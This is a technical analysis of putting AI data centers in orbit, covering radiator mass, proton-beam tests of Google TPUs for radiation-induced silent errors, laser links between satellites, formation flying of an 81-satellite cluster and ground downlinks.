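Travis Beals told NPR that radiators are among the heaviest components on the current mission and that his team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips. Scientific American also lists the mass of large radiators as a drawback of computing in orbit.

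*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an analysis by the research organization Forethought, calls cooling "more tractable than commonly assumed". It estimates that passive radiators made of light carbon-fiber panels with special coatings could remove 170 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram. That is 13 to 28 times as much as radiators of the space station's era, which implies that the older radiators remove about 13 watts per kilogram.

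By Forethought's figures, radiators for the 48-TPU satellite would weigh 72 to 153 kg, somewhat more than the 53 to 105 kg of batteries in the earlier example. Radiators like the space station's would weigh about 2,000 kg, more than three Starlink v2 mini satellites.

Beals's remark suggests that the prototype's radiators remove far less heat per kilogram than Forethought's figures of 170 to 360 watts. At those figures, removing a kilowatt would take 3 to 6 kg of radiator, which could hardly be among the heaviest parts of a refrigerator-sized satellite. But there is little need for a first prototype to use the lightest hardware, and some of the weight may help store heat during a run.

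Starlink offers better evidence that large satellites can cool themselves without enormous radiators. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates 19 square meters of radiator for the Starlink v2 mini, but notes that the radiators look two to three times smaller in pictures. Its assumed power of 40 kilowatts may be too high. Google's researchers estimate 28 kilowatts in full sunlight. With a third of each orbit in shadow, the average would be about 19 kilowatts, which would explain much of the difference. If so, SpaceX already has many satellites in orbit that shed nearly as much heat as the 48-TPU example.

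The paper describes passive cooling as plausible even for a 100-kilowatt satellite, which would avoid the cost of pumps and the power they use. At 350 K, such a satellite needs a panel of about 70 square meters, more than 8 meters on a side if square. Heat pipes would have to carry the heat several meters from a small group of very hot chips, which is harder than cooling a Starlink satellite, where much of the heat is spread over the antennas.

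Very light radiators also have little mass to spare for protection. The radiator in the tether proposal removes 2 kilowatts with 6 square meters of panel and a mass of 5 kg. That is 400 watts per kilogram, better than Forethought's most optimistic figure. A plain aluminum sheet of that area and mass would be 0.3 millimeters thick, and the radiator's 5 kg also has to include tubes, water and graphite fins. Turyshev treats puncture resistance as a central part of radiator design, and thicker walls or spare loops add mass. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* also counts the extra mass needed to let an operator isolate a fault and replace one unit instead of the whole satellite.

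On this evidence, radiator mass is a serious design problem but not a reason to rule out large data centers in orbit. Even at 85 watts per kilogram, half of Forethought's lower figure, the 48-TPU satellite's radiators would weigh about 300 kg, which is expensive but possible to launch. However, nobody has yet shown that panels this light can cool AI chips for five years.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite without a separate radiator. The satellite is a long array of thousands of panels, each with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips between them. Each panel supports its own solar cells, and the cooling has no moving parts. Beals has suggested a similar combination for Google's largest constellations.

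The temperatures are surprisingly manageable. A panel facing the Sun has to radiate heat whether or not it carries chips. If both faces have an emissivity of 0.9, a panel that sends its electricity elsewhere settles at about 46 °C. Using that electricity to run chips on the panel raises its temperature to about 64 °C, and the chips would be somewhat hotter.

But each square meter generates only about 270 watts, too little for one of the 300-watt TPUs in the earlier example. The chips would have to be small or far apart, and a large chip's heat would still have to spread across the whole panel. Spacing the chips out also makes the connections between them longer and slower, so most designs keep them together. The paper's proposal is for inference, where a chip can often work alone.

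## Testing whether radiation corrupts the results

Radiation can damage a TPU or cause errors in its calculations. In the orbits Google wants to use, most of the particles that get through a satellite's shielding are protons. Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in belts around the planet, and others come from the Sun or from outside the solar system.

In 2025 Google reported testing Trillium chips in a proton beam on the ground. The chips survived more than five years' worth of radiation but occasionally produced wrong results without warning. Such errors seem rare enough to be acceptable for answering questions but could be a serious problem for training.

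### Slow damage and sudden errors

Radiation knocks electrons loose in the thin layers of insulation inside transistors and leaves positive charge behind. As the charge builds up over the years, transistors switch at the wrong voltage or leak current when they should be off. The chip may draw more power, slow down or lose data. Restarting it doesn't help, and eventually it stops working.

This damage depends on the total ionizing dose, which engineers measure in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Absorbing about 400 rad all at once kills roughly half of people who get no treatment.

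A single-event effect is a sudden fault caused by one particle, and it can happen on a satellite's first day. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on a satellite AI chip design with built-in redundancy, describes two kinds. In an upset, the particle flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. In a transient, it creates a brief false pulse in the circuits that do the calculating, and the chip may store the wrong value if the pulse arrives just as the clock ticks. A hit on a shared part, such as the scheduler that hands out work, can spoil the results of many processing units at once.

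The chip is usually unharmed, and repeating the calculation gives the right answer, but it is hard to know when to repeat it. Some single-event effects crash the computer or trigger a memory error, which software can detect. Others cause silent data corruption, a wrong result that no error check reports.

### Running a TPU in a proton beam

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Trillium and its AMD host server at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis. The laboratory's cyclotron, a circular particle accelerator, produced protons with an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV), which travel at just over a third of the speed of light.

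The team left the heatsinks on so that the chips could run at full power. The large heatsink on top would have blocked the proton beam, so they aimed it from underneath, through the chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. They used radiation-sensitive film to confirm that the protons got through. The protons lost energy on the way and reached the chip with a spread of energies below 67 MeV. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover both the processor and the high-bandwidth memory beside it.

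Three kinds of software ran during the tests:

- Memory tests wrote patterns into the high-bandwidth memory and read them back. They recorded each error and carried on.
- Computing tests worked the arithmetic units hard but used little of that memory. They stopped at the first significant error.
- An end-to-end test ran a transformer, the type of model behind Gemma, and also stopped at the first significant error.

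The researchers used standard modeling software to estimate the dose in their intended orbit, so that they could compare it with the dose from the beam. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, a chip would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years. These figures are calculated, and nobody has yet checked them with a TPU in orbit, although *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* says Google "observed" this dose.

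The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute. A chip absorbed a year's dose in 75 minutes at the lowest setting and five years' dose in 45 seconds at the highest.

### Survival and error rates

The high-bandwidth memory was the part most sensitive to radiation damage that builds up over time. Its stress tests began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, 2.7 times the five-year dose. The other tests kept running up to 15,000 rad, the dose from a century in orbit, and the team found no permanent failure that it could attribute to total dose.

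In his summary of the research, Beals called the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard". That is fair for slow damage, since engineers often ask for a part to survive about twice its expected dose. However, the 15 krad result comes from a single chip, and chips from different production batches can vary. His summary also gives no rates for the sudden errors, which are the more worrying part of the results:

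| Event | Average dose per event | Expected events a year at 150 rad |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in a TPU | About 17 rad (14.4 to 20, depending on the workload) | 8.8 per chip |
| Uncorrectable error in high-bandwidth memory | 44 rad | 3.4 per chip |
| System crash during TPU tests | 5,000 rad | 0.03 per chip |
| Host crash from a hit on its processor | 450 rad | 0.33 per host |
| Host crash from a hit on its memory | 400 rad | 0.38 per host |

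The memory figure is an average over 203 errors, so chance alone should not have shifted it by more than about 14%. The researchers inferred that most silent errors came from the processor's logic and the small, fast memory on the same piece of silicon, because results were sometimes wrong when the high-bandwidth memory had reported no uncorrectable error.

Adding the two host rates gives a crash about every 17 months. The host, an ordinary server, is therefore much more likely to crash than the TPU, and when it crashes, every TPU it controls stops.

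To apply these results elsewhere, engineers convert them into a cross-section, the size of an imaginary target that a proton has to hit to cause an error. In this beam, one rad corresponds to 7.9 million protons through each square centimeter. If an error occurs once per D rad, the cross-section in square centimeters is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{7.9\times10^{6}\times D}$$

One silent error per 17 rad corresponds to a cross-section of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ cm², the area of a square less than a thousandth of a millimeter on each side. Nearly every proton that crosses the chip does no noticeable harm. Multiplying the cross-section by the number of protons expected in another orbit gives a first estimate of the error rate there.

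### Wrong answers

A TPU running all year would have about nine silent corruptions, or one per 1,000 hours. At one inference a second, that is one per 3.6 million inferences, ranging from 3.0 to 4.2 million across the workloads. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues round this to about one in 3 million and consider it probably acceptable. They are surely right about chatbots, because language models make ordinary mistakes far more often.

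The haiku took about a second, so radiation had about a one in 3.6 million chance of silently corrupting it. Even the 3,000-reply test described earlier would have a 0.3% chance of catching such an error.

The effect of an error depends on which bit flips. AI chips commonly store a number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's rough size) and seven for the finer digits. Flipping the last of the finer digits changes 0.5 to 0.504, which would hardly affect a model's output, but flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

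A number that large can overwhelm everything the model adds it to. It can also produce infinity or "not a number", the value a computer stores for an undefined result, and that value spreads through later calculations. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which simulated flipped bits in models' weights, lists incoherent text, drifting meaning and abrupt failures among the possible results. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's vulnerability depends on its architecture, its size and the complexity of the task, so Google's rate for its own transformer test may not hold for every model.

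One fault can also spoil many answers. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test in which a different AI chip sorted ten test images into categories while in a proton beam. At one point the chip answered 39 times in a row with a category that none of the images belonged to. It was still running at its normal speed, so a monitor that checked only whether answers were arriving would not have detected the fault.

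That chip was programmable, with circuits that depend on settings held in memory, so it may be more prone to lasting faults than a TPU. But Google's transformer test stopped at the first significant error, so it measured how often faults start without counting how many answers each one spoils. If a typical fault spoiled 39 answers, about one answer in 90,000 would be bad instead of one in 3.6 million.

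### Why training is harder

Ten thousand TPUs running all year would have about 88,000 silent corruptions, or one every six minutes. A smaller system of 81 satellites with 48 TPUs each would have one about every 15 minutes.

This problem is much rarer in training on the ground. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports of disruptions every one to two weeks while Google trained its Gemini models, and of six incidents in a 54-day run at Meta. A rate of one every six minutes is more than 1,000 times as high. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in size and the companies could count only the errors they noticed.

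On the ground, most silent errors come from worn or badly made chips, which technicians can find and replace. Radiation strikes healthy chips at random, so removing a chip after an error doesn't prevent the next one.

An error during training can end up in the model, whereas an error during inference usually disappears once the chip finishes the answer. In training, each chip calculates a gradient, a list of how much to adjust every weight, and the system averages the gradients from all the chips before updating the model. One bad gradient can therefore change every chip's copy of the weights.

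Altenbernd and colleagues trained a small model and flipped chosen bits in its matrix multiplications during one of every ten training steps. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Errors in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, mostly caused brief disturbances. Errors in the backward pass, when software calculates the gradient, were worse. The gradient's overall size, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs and to infinity in a few.

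Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that some errors in the forward pass also do lasting harm. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers a transformer uses to calculate which other words matter to the one it is processing, did the most persistent damage. They barely disturbed the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, but left the largest change at the end of training. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded.

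The two studies disagree partly because they injected errors differently. Xia and colleagues flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers at a time, far more than one proton is likely to flip. But they disturbed 1% of training steps, which is realistic for a large system in orbit. If a step on 10,000 TPUs takes ten seconds, radiation would silently corrupt nearly 3% of steps.

Watching the loss is not enough to catch the damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports experiments on real faulty machines in which the loss stayed close to normal while the weights drifted toward a different solution. That solution may not be worse, but engineers would not know whether it was. Google's researchers say the effect on training needs further study.

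### Catching and undoing errors

Radiation-hardened chips would avoid much of the problem, and Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two commercial chips. But *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules them out for AI because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. More shielding helps only up to a point. A 67 MeV proton can cross 18 mm of aluminum, and each extra 10 mm adds 27 kg per square meter. Operators therefore have to accept some errors and handle them in hardware and software.

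Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a flipped one. The usual version adds eight bits to every 64, an increase of 12.5%. It can correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two, but three or more may go undetected. It also can't help if the processor calculates a wrong number and stores it correctly. Most of the silent errors in Google's test seem to have arisen this way.

Checksums can protect some of the arithmetic. Software adds a row and a column of totals before multiplying two tables of numbers, and checks afterwards that the totals still agree. This works for multiplication and addition, but a transformer also uses operations that don't preserve totals. Altenbernd and colleagues consider it hard to protect a whole training run this way.

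A more thorough method is to do every calculation twice and compare the results. This works well for catching radiation errors because two random hits are very unlikely to produce the same mistake. However, a satellite with 48 TPUs would do the work of only 24 while still needing solar panels and radiators for all 48.

Xia and colleagues reduced the extra computation by repeating only the calculation of queries and keys. To catch other errors in the forward pass, their system checks whether one chip's numbers suddenly grow or shrink relative to the other chips'. It also rescales gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than enlarge it. Training took 1.65% to 6.76% longer, and the results stayed close to those of error-free runs. They tested the system on models with about 1 billion weights or fewer, so its performance on the largest models is unknown.

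Once software detects an error, it can often repeat the last training step. Altenbernd and colleagues found that this works on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. With ten-second steps and an error every six minutes, the repeats would take about 3% of the computing time.

Crashes need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training job. Saving often wastes time on copying, while saving rarely means repeating more work after a crash. The share of time lost is roughly

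$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

where C is the time needed to save, τ is the time between saves, M is the average time between crashes and R is the time needed to restart. The best interval is τ = √(2CM).

Ten thousand TPUs would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 15 minutes. If each error stops the job, saving a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and restarting takes 30, the system should save about every 136 seconds and would lose about 18% of its time. Going back to a checkpoint after every silent error as well would raise the loss to about 40%. Repeating only the last step after silent errors would keep it near 21%, plus the time spent detecting them.

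Based on these illustrative figures, radiation would probably make training in orbit slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Better software could restore one chip's memory from a neighbor without stopping the others. An error that goes unnoticed for an hour is a bigger problem, because every checkpoint saved in that hour contains the damage.

### Differences between the beam and orbit

Google's published test used only protons, but cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei. An iron nucleus has 26 times a proton's charge and, at the same speed, deposits nearly 700 times as much energy along its path. It can flip several bits at once, and error-correcting memory may not be able to repair them.

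Radiation can also cause latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that continues until someone cuts the power and can burn the chip out. Protons sometimes cause latch-up indirectly, by knocking fragments out of the silicon, so the TPUs' survival in the proton beam is encouraging. But these fragments deposit less energy than the heaviest cosmic rays. Testing with heavy ions on the ground would provide much better evidence and be quicker than waiting for rare hits in orbit.

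The radiation also varies along the orbit. Over South America and the South Atlantic, the inner radiation belt dips close to the Earth, and a satellite at 650 km picks up much of its proton dose there. Solar storms can send extra protons toward the poles, which a sun-synchronous satellite crosses on every orbit. Errors that average one every six minutes could therefore come in sudden bursts separated by long quiet periods.

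Suppose a cluster of 10,000 TPUs received 90% of its dose in 5% of the time. During those periods it would have a silent error every 20 seconds. The operator could avoid most of these errors by pausing training then, which would give up 5% of the computing time, but data in memory would still be exposed to radiation.

A fast test may also misjudge the damage from a slow dose of radiation. Some of the charge trapped in a chip's insulation leaks away over months, which reduces the damage from a slow dose, but other defects take time to develop. In orbit, the chips will age and go through thousands of temperature swings while they absorb the radiation.

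### How little one satellite can measure

If one TPU at a time runs for 20% of the satellite's planned year in orbit, the chips will absorb a total of 30 rad while running. At an average of one silent corruption per 17 rad, that gives an expected 30 ÷ 17 = 1.8 corruptions. Having four chips doesn't raise this number, because they take turns.

This estimate assumes that the dose is 150 rad a year, that orbital radiation causes errors at the same rate per rad as the beam, that the runs are spread evenly around the orbit, and that software checks every result. The dose is uncertain partly because the prototype's altitude is uncertain. The expected number falls to 1.3 with a duty cycle of 15% and the 15-minute runs that NPR reported.

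The actual number will depend heavily on luck. If errors strike independently, the chance of seeing exactly k of them when the expected number is λ follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The table gives the chances over a year at a 20% duty cycle:

| True error rate | Expected errors | Chance of none | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Google's estimate | 0.9 | 41% | 0.2% |
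| Equal to Google's estimate | 1.8 | 17% | 3% |
| Twice Google's estimate | 3.5 | 3% | 28% |
| Five times Google's estimate | 8.8 | 0.01% | 94% |

A year with no errors would be good evidence that the true error rate is below five times Google's estimate, but it could easily happen even if the estimate were exactly right. If the satellite recorded two errors in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about a seventh of Google's estimate to about four times it.

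Measuring the error rate to within 20% requires observing about 100 errors, which would take the prototype 57 years. A satellite with 48 TPUs running all year would have more than 400 errors.

Google could expect to see more errors by running the chips mainly over the South Atlantic. If 90% of the dose arrives there and the runs cover all of that dose, the expected number of errors rises from 1.8 to about eight. The engineers would need to know how much radiation the chips received during each run, which a small sensor beside the chips could measure. They could also use the sensor to check the estimate of 150 rad a year.

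The satellite can reveal even less about slow damage, because each chip should absorb only about 150 rad in the year, less than a tenth of the dose at which the memory first showed irregularities in the beam test. Radiation would wear out a chip within the year only if the dose estimate or the ground test were badly wrong.

Stanciuc reported on 1 November that Google was about to test how heat and radiation affect the chips. No radiation results from the satellite appear to have been published by early December. Even if the tests began at once, there was about an 86% chance that the first month would pass without a silent corruption.

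## Linking satellites into one computer

A satellite with 48 TPUs could answer questions on its own, but training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that the network in Google's TPU supercomputers carries hundreds of gigabits per second (Gbps) for each chip. A commercial laser link between two satellites carries 1 to 100 Gbps in total. Google wants every link to carry about 10 terabits per second (Tbps), or 10,000 Gbps.

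### How a slow link holds up training

Suppose 81 satellites train a model with 100 billion weights, each using different data. After every step they have to average their gradients, the lists of adjustments to the weights. At two bytes per weight, a gradient takes up 200 gigabytes. In one common method, the satellites pass pieces of it around a ring, adding as they go, and then pass the totals around again. Each satellite therefore sends nearly twice the gradient's size, or about 400 gigabytes:

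- At 100 Gbps, this takes 32 seconds.
- At 10 Tbps, it takes a third of a second.

If the calculations in each step take ten seconds, the chips are idle about three-quarters of the time with the slower link and about 3% of the time with the faster one. Software can shorten the wait by sending the first results while the chips are still working on the rest, but the slower link's 32-second transfer would still leave them idle for at least 22 seconds per step.

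Distance adds a delay that more bandwidth cannot remove. Wang and colleagues consider satellites spread evenly around an orbit at 800 km, with about 4,900 km between neighbors. If a model is too big for one satellite and runs on two of them, each token is delayed by at least 16.4 milliseconds while a signal crosses the gap. This would limit one user to about 60 tokens per second, even if the calculations took no time. The delay across 2 km is 6.7 microseconds.

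### The link budget

Engineers use a link budget to account for the light that a laser link sends, loses and receives. Google's example uses a 5-watt laser and a 10 cm wide telescope at each end. After 5,000 km, a typical distance for today's links, the beam has a radius of at least 95 meters. The receiving telescope catches only the light that falls on its 10 cm opening.

The Friis formula gives the received power:

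$$P_R = P_T\,G_T\,G_R\left(\frac{\lambda}{4\pi d}\right)^2 L$$

P_T is the transmitted power and d is the distance. G_T and G_R are the gains of the two telescopes, which measure how tightly they concentrate light. Each is 105.1 decibels, or about 3.24 × 10¹⁰. The wavelength λ is 1.55 micrometers, and L allows for other losses of 3 decibels, or about half the light. At 5,000 km, the term in brackets squared comes to 6.1 × 10⁻²⁸, so

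5 × (3.24 × 10¹⁰)² × 6.1 × 10⁻²⁸ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ watts

A satellite 5,000 km away receives 1.6 microwatts, about one part in three million of the light that left the laser. That is enough for existing links, which typically work with about one microwatt. The faster data-center transceivers that Google wants to use need about 10 microwatts per channel, so 24 channels need 240 microwatts, 150 times what arrives at that distance.

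Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the satellites can get 150 times as much light by flying √150, or about 12.2, times closer together:

5,000 ÷ 12.2 = about 410 km

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a limit of about 300 km. At that distance the formula predicts 0.44 milliwatts, nearly twice the minimum, which would leave some light to spare for imperfect aim.

An experiment in orbit fits this calculation. In March 2025 a Beijing company, Laser Starcom, announced that two of its satellites had reached 400 Gbps over 640 km. At that distance, Google's telescopes and laser would deliver about 98 microwatts, nearly ten times what one 400 Gbps channel needs. The commercial range of 1 to 100 Gbps is therefore a little out of date as a description of what lasers in orbit can do, although 400 Gbps is only a twenty-fifth of Google's target.

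Google's example puts neighboring satellites only 100 to 200 meters apart. This spacing is better explained by the room that short distances make for several beams side by side than by a shortage of light alone. In his summary of the research, Beals wrote that Google's links need "thousands of times" more received power than usual, and that the satellites should therefore fly kilometers apart or less. However, the paper's figures give a factor of 150 and a distance of hundreds of kilometers.

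### From 24 channels to parallel beams

Google would fill each beam with 24 channels, using a method called dense wavelength-division multiplexing. Each channel has its own laser at a slightly different infrared wavelength, and the receiver separates them much as a prism separates colors. At 400 Gbps per channel, the total is

24 × 400 Gbps = 9,600 Gbps = 9.6 Tbps

These channels take up half of the C-band, the wavelength range that long-distance fiber networks mainly use. Presumably the other half would carry data in the opposite direction. Packing the channels more closely would fit 32 of them, which would carry 12.8 Tbps.

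The transceivers reach 400 Gbps by varying both the strength and the timing of the light waves, which lets them send eight bits at once. Switching a laser on and off sends only one bit at a time, but the receiver needs 71 photons per bit rather than about 196. The higher photon requirement is another reason these links need so much light.

Within a few kilometers the Friis formula stops working. At 2.8 km it predicts that the receiver would collect more than the 5 watts the laser sends. Over such short distances the beam hardly spreads, and a telescope can catch nearly all of it. The longest distance L at which this works depends on the beam's radius a at the telescope:

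$$L = \frac{\pi a^2}{\lambda}$$

Halving the beam's width cuts its reach to a quarter, but four of the narrower beams fit where one did before. Total bandwidth therefore rises as the distance falls:

| Distance between satellites | Width of each beam's optics | Beams in a 10 cm square array | Total at 9.6 Tbps per beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 cm | 1 | 9.6 Tbps |
| 1.25 km | 5 cm | 4 | 38.4 Tbps |
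| 0.32 km | 2.5 cm | 16 | 153.6 Tbps |

Electricity would probably limit the number of beams before space in the telescope did. A 400 Gbps transceiver of this kind draws roughly 20 watts, so one 24-channel beam needs about 0.5 kilowatts at each end. A satellite linked to four neighbors by one beam each would use about 2 kilowatts, which fits within the 4.8 kilowatts that the earlier 48-TPU example allows for host computers and networking. With 16 beams on every link, the transceivers would draw about 31 kilowatts, more than the whole satellite uses in that example.

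In a laboratory test, Google's team used a single pair of off-the-shelf transceivers to send 800 Gbps in each direction at once, or 1.6 Tbps in total, across a short gap without fiber. The test is good evidence that data-center equipment can work without a cable, but 800 Gbps is only a twelfth of 9.6 Tbps, and the equipment was stationary, whereas satellites move relative to each other.

Both ends of a laser link move in orbit. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) describes finding the other satellite and staying pointed at it as the main challenge for these links, which need fast steering mirrors that make thousands of corrections a second. For a 5 km link, Google would allow the beam to wander by 5 millimeters, an aiming error of one microradian (a millionth of a radian). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say commercial terminals already achieve this accuracy over thousands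 of kilometers. At a few hundred meters, the aim can be less precise, but the neighboring satellite moves across the sky faster.

### How 81 satellites stay together

The 81 satellites in Google's example orbit in the same plane at an average altitude of 650 km. Ideally, they need no thrust to stay within 1 km of the central satellite.

The design keeps the satellites together by giving them all the same orbital period. The central satellite follows a circle, while one at the edge follows a very slightly stretched orbit that takes it 500 meters above the center's altitude and, half an orbit later, 500 meters below it. The edge satellite moves more slowly near the top and falls behind, then moves faster near the bottom and catches up. After one trip around the Earth, it is back where it started relative to the center, having traced an ellipse around it 2 km long in the direction of flight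 and 1 km high. *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (2026) also uses equal orbital periods in its designs for clusters at 650 km.

The motion of a close neighbor looks simpler to an observer who keeps facing the same stars. Twice per orbit, the neighbor circles a fixed point 150 meters from the observer at a radius of 50 meters, so its distance varies between 100 and 200 meters.

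All 81 satellites move in this way, so the cluster behaves like a square grid drawn on a rubber sheet that is always stretched by a third along the direction of flight and squeezed by a third vertically. The direction of flight turns through 360° during each orbit. A stretched sheet looks the same after half a turn, so the cluster goes through its changes of shape twice per orbit. A square grid with 150-meter spacing has exactly 81 points within 750 meters of its center, and stretching it by a third moves the farthest ones out to 1 km.

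This arrangement suits laser links because each satellite keeps the same neighbors, so its lasers never have to switch to new ones. Each laser still has to turn about 20° to either side to follow its target. When two satellites are closest, the direction between them changes by about 1,000 microradians a second. With beams 2 cm wide and the same 10% allowance for wandering, a mirror that stopped turning would be off target within about a hundredth of a second.

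The grid has 140 pairs of direct neighbors. If each pair had one 9.6 Tbps link, the cluster could move about 1.3 petabits (1,300 terabits) per second in each direction. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts traffic inside data centers on the ground on a similar scale.

### Fuel and bigger clusters

The Earth's equatorial bulge, which keeps the orbit facing the Sun, also slowly distorts the cluster. This drift is predictable, so Google's researchers corrected for most of it by changing the proportions of the ellipses from 2:1 to 2:1.0037. Thrusters would correct the rest with speed changes that total less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer between a satellite and the cluster's center.

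A satellite at the edge of the cluster would need a total velocity change of at most 15 meters per second over five years. If it weighed 575 kg, like a Starlink v2 mini, and its electric thruster expelled gas at 15 km per second, it would use about 0.6 kg of propellant, too little to be an obstacle to a cluster of this size.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* models a gigawatt data center with 8,000 satellites. In Google's flat design, the number of satellites grows with the square of the radius, so 8,000 at the same spacing would need a radius of about 10 km. Satellites at the edge would need velocity changes totaling up to 30 meters per second a year to hold formation, which is still manageable.

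The network may be harder to enlarge than the formation. *The Cost and Network Limits* paper describes designs that link each satellite to four neighbors in a flat grid or six in a three-dimensional one. Both designs add wrap-around links, which join the two ends of every row so that data never has to cross the whole cluster one satellite at a time. The paper describes these links as especially challenging. In the flat 8,000-satellite cluster, they would be up to 20 km long, too long for parallel beams. A beam running along a row would also hit the satellites in between unless some of them moved out of the plane.

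### What the simulation leaves out

Google's figure of 3 meters per second comes from what the researchers call a "simplistic numerical calculation". It includes the Earth's gravity and bulge. It leaves out drag from the thin air at 650 km, the pressure of sunlight, errors in measuring the satellites' positions, and satellites that break down. The team calculated positions to within centimeters but warns that the model may differ from reality by much more.

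Drag changes the cluster's shape only when it slows some satellites more than others. At this altitude, drag could plausibly slow a satellite by a ten-millionth of a meter per second every second. Suppose that rate differs by 5% between two neighbors because one has turned slightly or weighs a little less. Without corrections, the distance between them would change by about 56 meters in one day and 220 meters in two. Canceling the difference would take very little fuel, since it requires a velocity change of only about 0.16 meters per second a year, but the operator would have to make corrections frequently.

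a.i. solutions, which sells software for planning space missions, has simulated the same 81-satellite cluster. The company first reproduced Google's ideal pattern, then added the bulge and drag and watched the shape drift. Its demonstration confirms the pattern, but says little about how well a control system could maintain it.

*Decentralized Formation Control with Differential Drag for Close-Proximity Satellite Clusters* (2026) describes how to steer satellites using the same drag that disturbs their formation. A satellite that turns more of its surface toward the oncoming air slows slightly more than its neighbors, and sunlight can provide a similar push. By changing its angle, a satellite can adjust its place in the formation without using propellant. The idea dates from the 1980s, and the paper applies it to closely spaced satellites similar to Starlink's while accounting for Earth's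 equatorial bulge. A data center satellite can't turn freely, however, because it also has to face the Sun and keep its lasers pointed at its neighbors.

Small measurement errors also grow quickly. If a satellite flies half a millimeter per second too fast, its average altitude is about a meter too high, and it takes slightly longer than its neighbors to orbit the Earth. It falls behind by about 130 meters in a day, almost the average distance to the next satellite. The cluster therefore needs frequent, precise measurements of how its satellites move relative to each other. The laser links could help, since the time light takes to travel between two satellites can be used to calculate the distance between them.

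A satellite that stops responding can't correct its drift, so it leaves its place in the grid. Its neighbors have to move out of the way, and up to four links are lost. The remaining satellites could easily take over its user requests, but a training job would probably have to stop and restart from its last checkpoint, with the work divided again.

Google's flat layout makes a dead satellite more dangerous because all the satellites move in one plane, where a drifting one can cross its neighbors' paths. As a remedy, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention having each satellite also swing from side to side once per orbit. With the right timing, two satellites are farthest apart sideways when they are at the same height, and one is well above or below the other when the sideways gap closes. One can then drift past the other without hitting it, even if neither is under control. The differential-drag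 paper starts from a layout of this kind.

The remedy needs extra fuel if engineers produce the swing by giving the orbits slightly different tilts. Earth's equatorial bulge then turns the orbital planes at different rates, and the satellites drift apart sideways. For a 100-meter swing, stopping this drift would take a velocity change of nearly 5 meters per second a year, compared with the 3 meters per second a year that Google calculated for the edge of its flat cluster. Even the total would be modest, so a safer layout looks worth the extra fuel.

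### Sending data to the ground

For a pilot project, Google plans to use radio, which works through clouds. Radio can carry a lot of text. If each of a satellite's 48 TPUs produced 1,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, their combined output would be only 1.5 megabits per second. Wang and colleagues report a speed of 220 megabits per second for one imaging satellite's radio.

Large files would take much longer to send. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it to the ground at 220 megabits per second would take about 20 hours of radio contact, or about 150 eight-minute passes. At 200 gigabits per second, it would take 80 seconds.

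A laser has already reached that speed from orbit. According to NASA, a payload called TBIRD, about the size of a tissue box, sent data at 200 Gbps to a ground station in California on 28 April 2023. It was designed to send several terabytes during a six-minute pass, and at full speed it could send 9 terabytes in that time.

TBIRD still seems to hold the speed record for a satellite-to-ground link. The nearest recent result is from China, where a satellite link peaked at 120 Gbps, according to the Aerospace Information Research Institute's *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (2026). The same team reached 60 Gbps in 2025.

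Japan's national communications laboratory (NICT, 2025) reported a steady 2 Tbps through turbulent city air, ten times TBIRD's speed but without a satellite. Its terminals were small enough for a satellite and used five channels of 400 Gbps, the channel speed Google plans to use between satellites. For 2026, the laboratory planned a much slower test between low orbit and the ground, at up to 10 Gbps.

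The atmosphere is the main reason this last step is harder than a link between satellites. Clouds block the beam, and pockets of warm and cool air bend it in constantly changing directions. Mirrors that adjust many times a second can correct some of the bending, but when a thick cloud is in the way, the satellite has to use a different ground station. If three stations each have clear skies 70% of the time and their weather is unrelated, at least one is clear about 97% of the time, though the satellite must also be within sight of that station.

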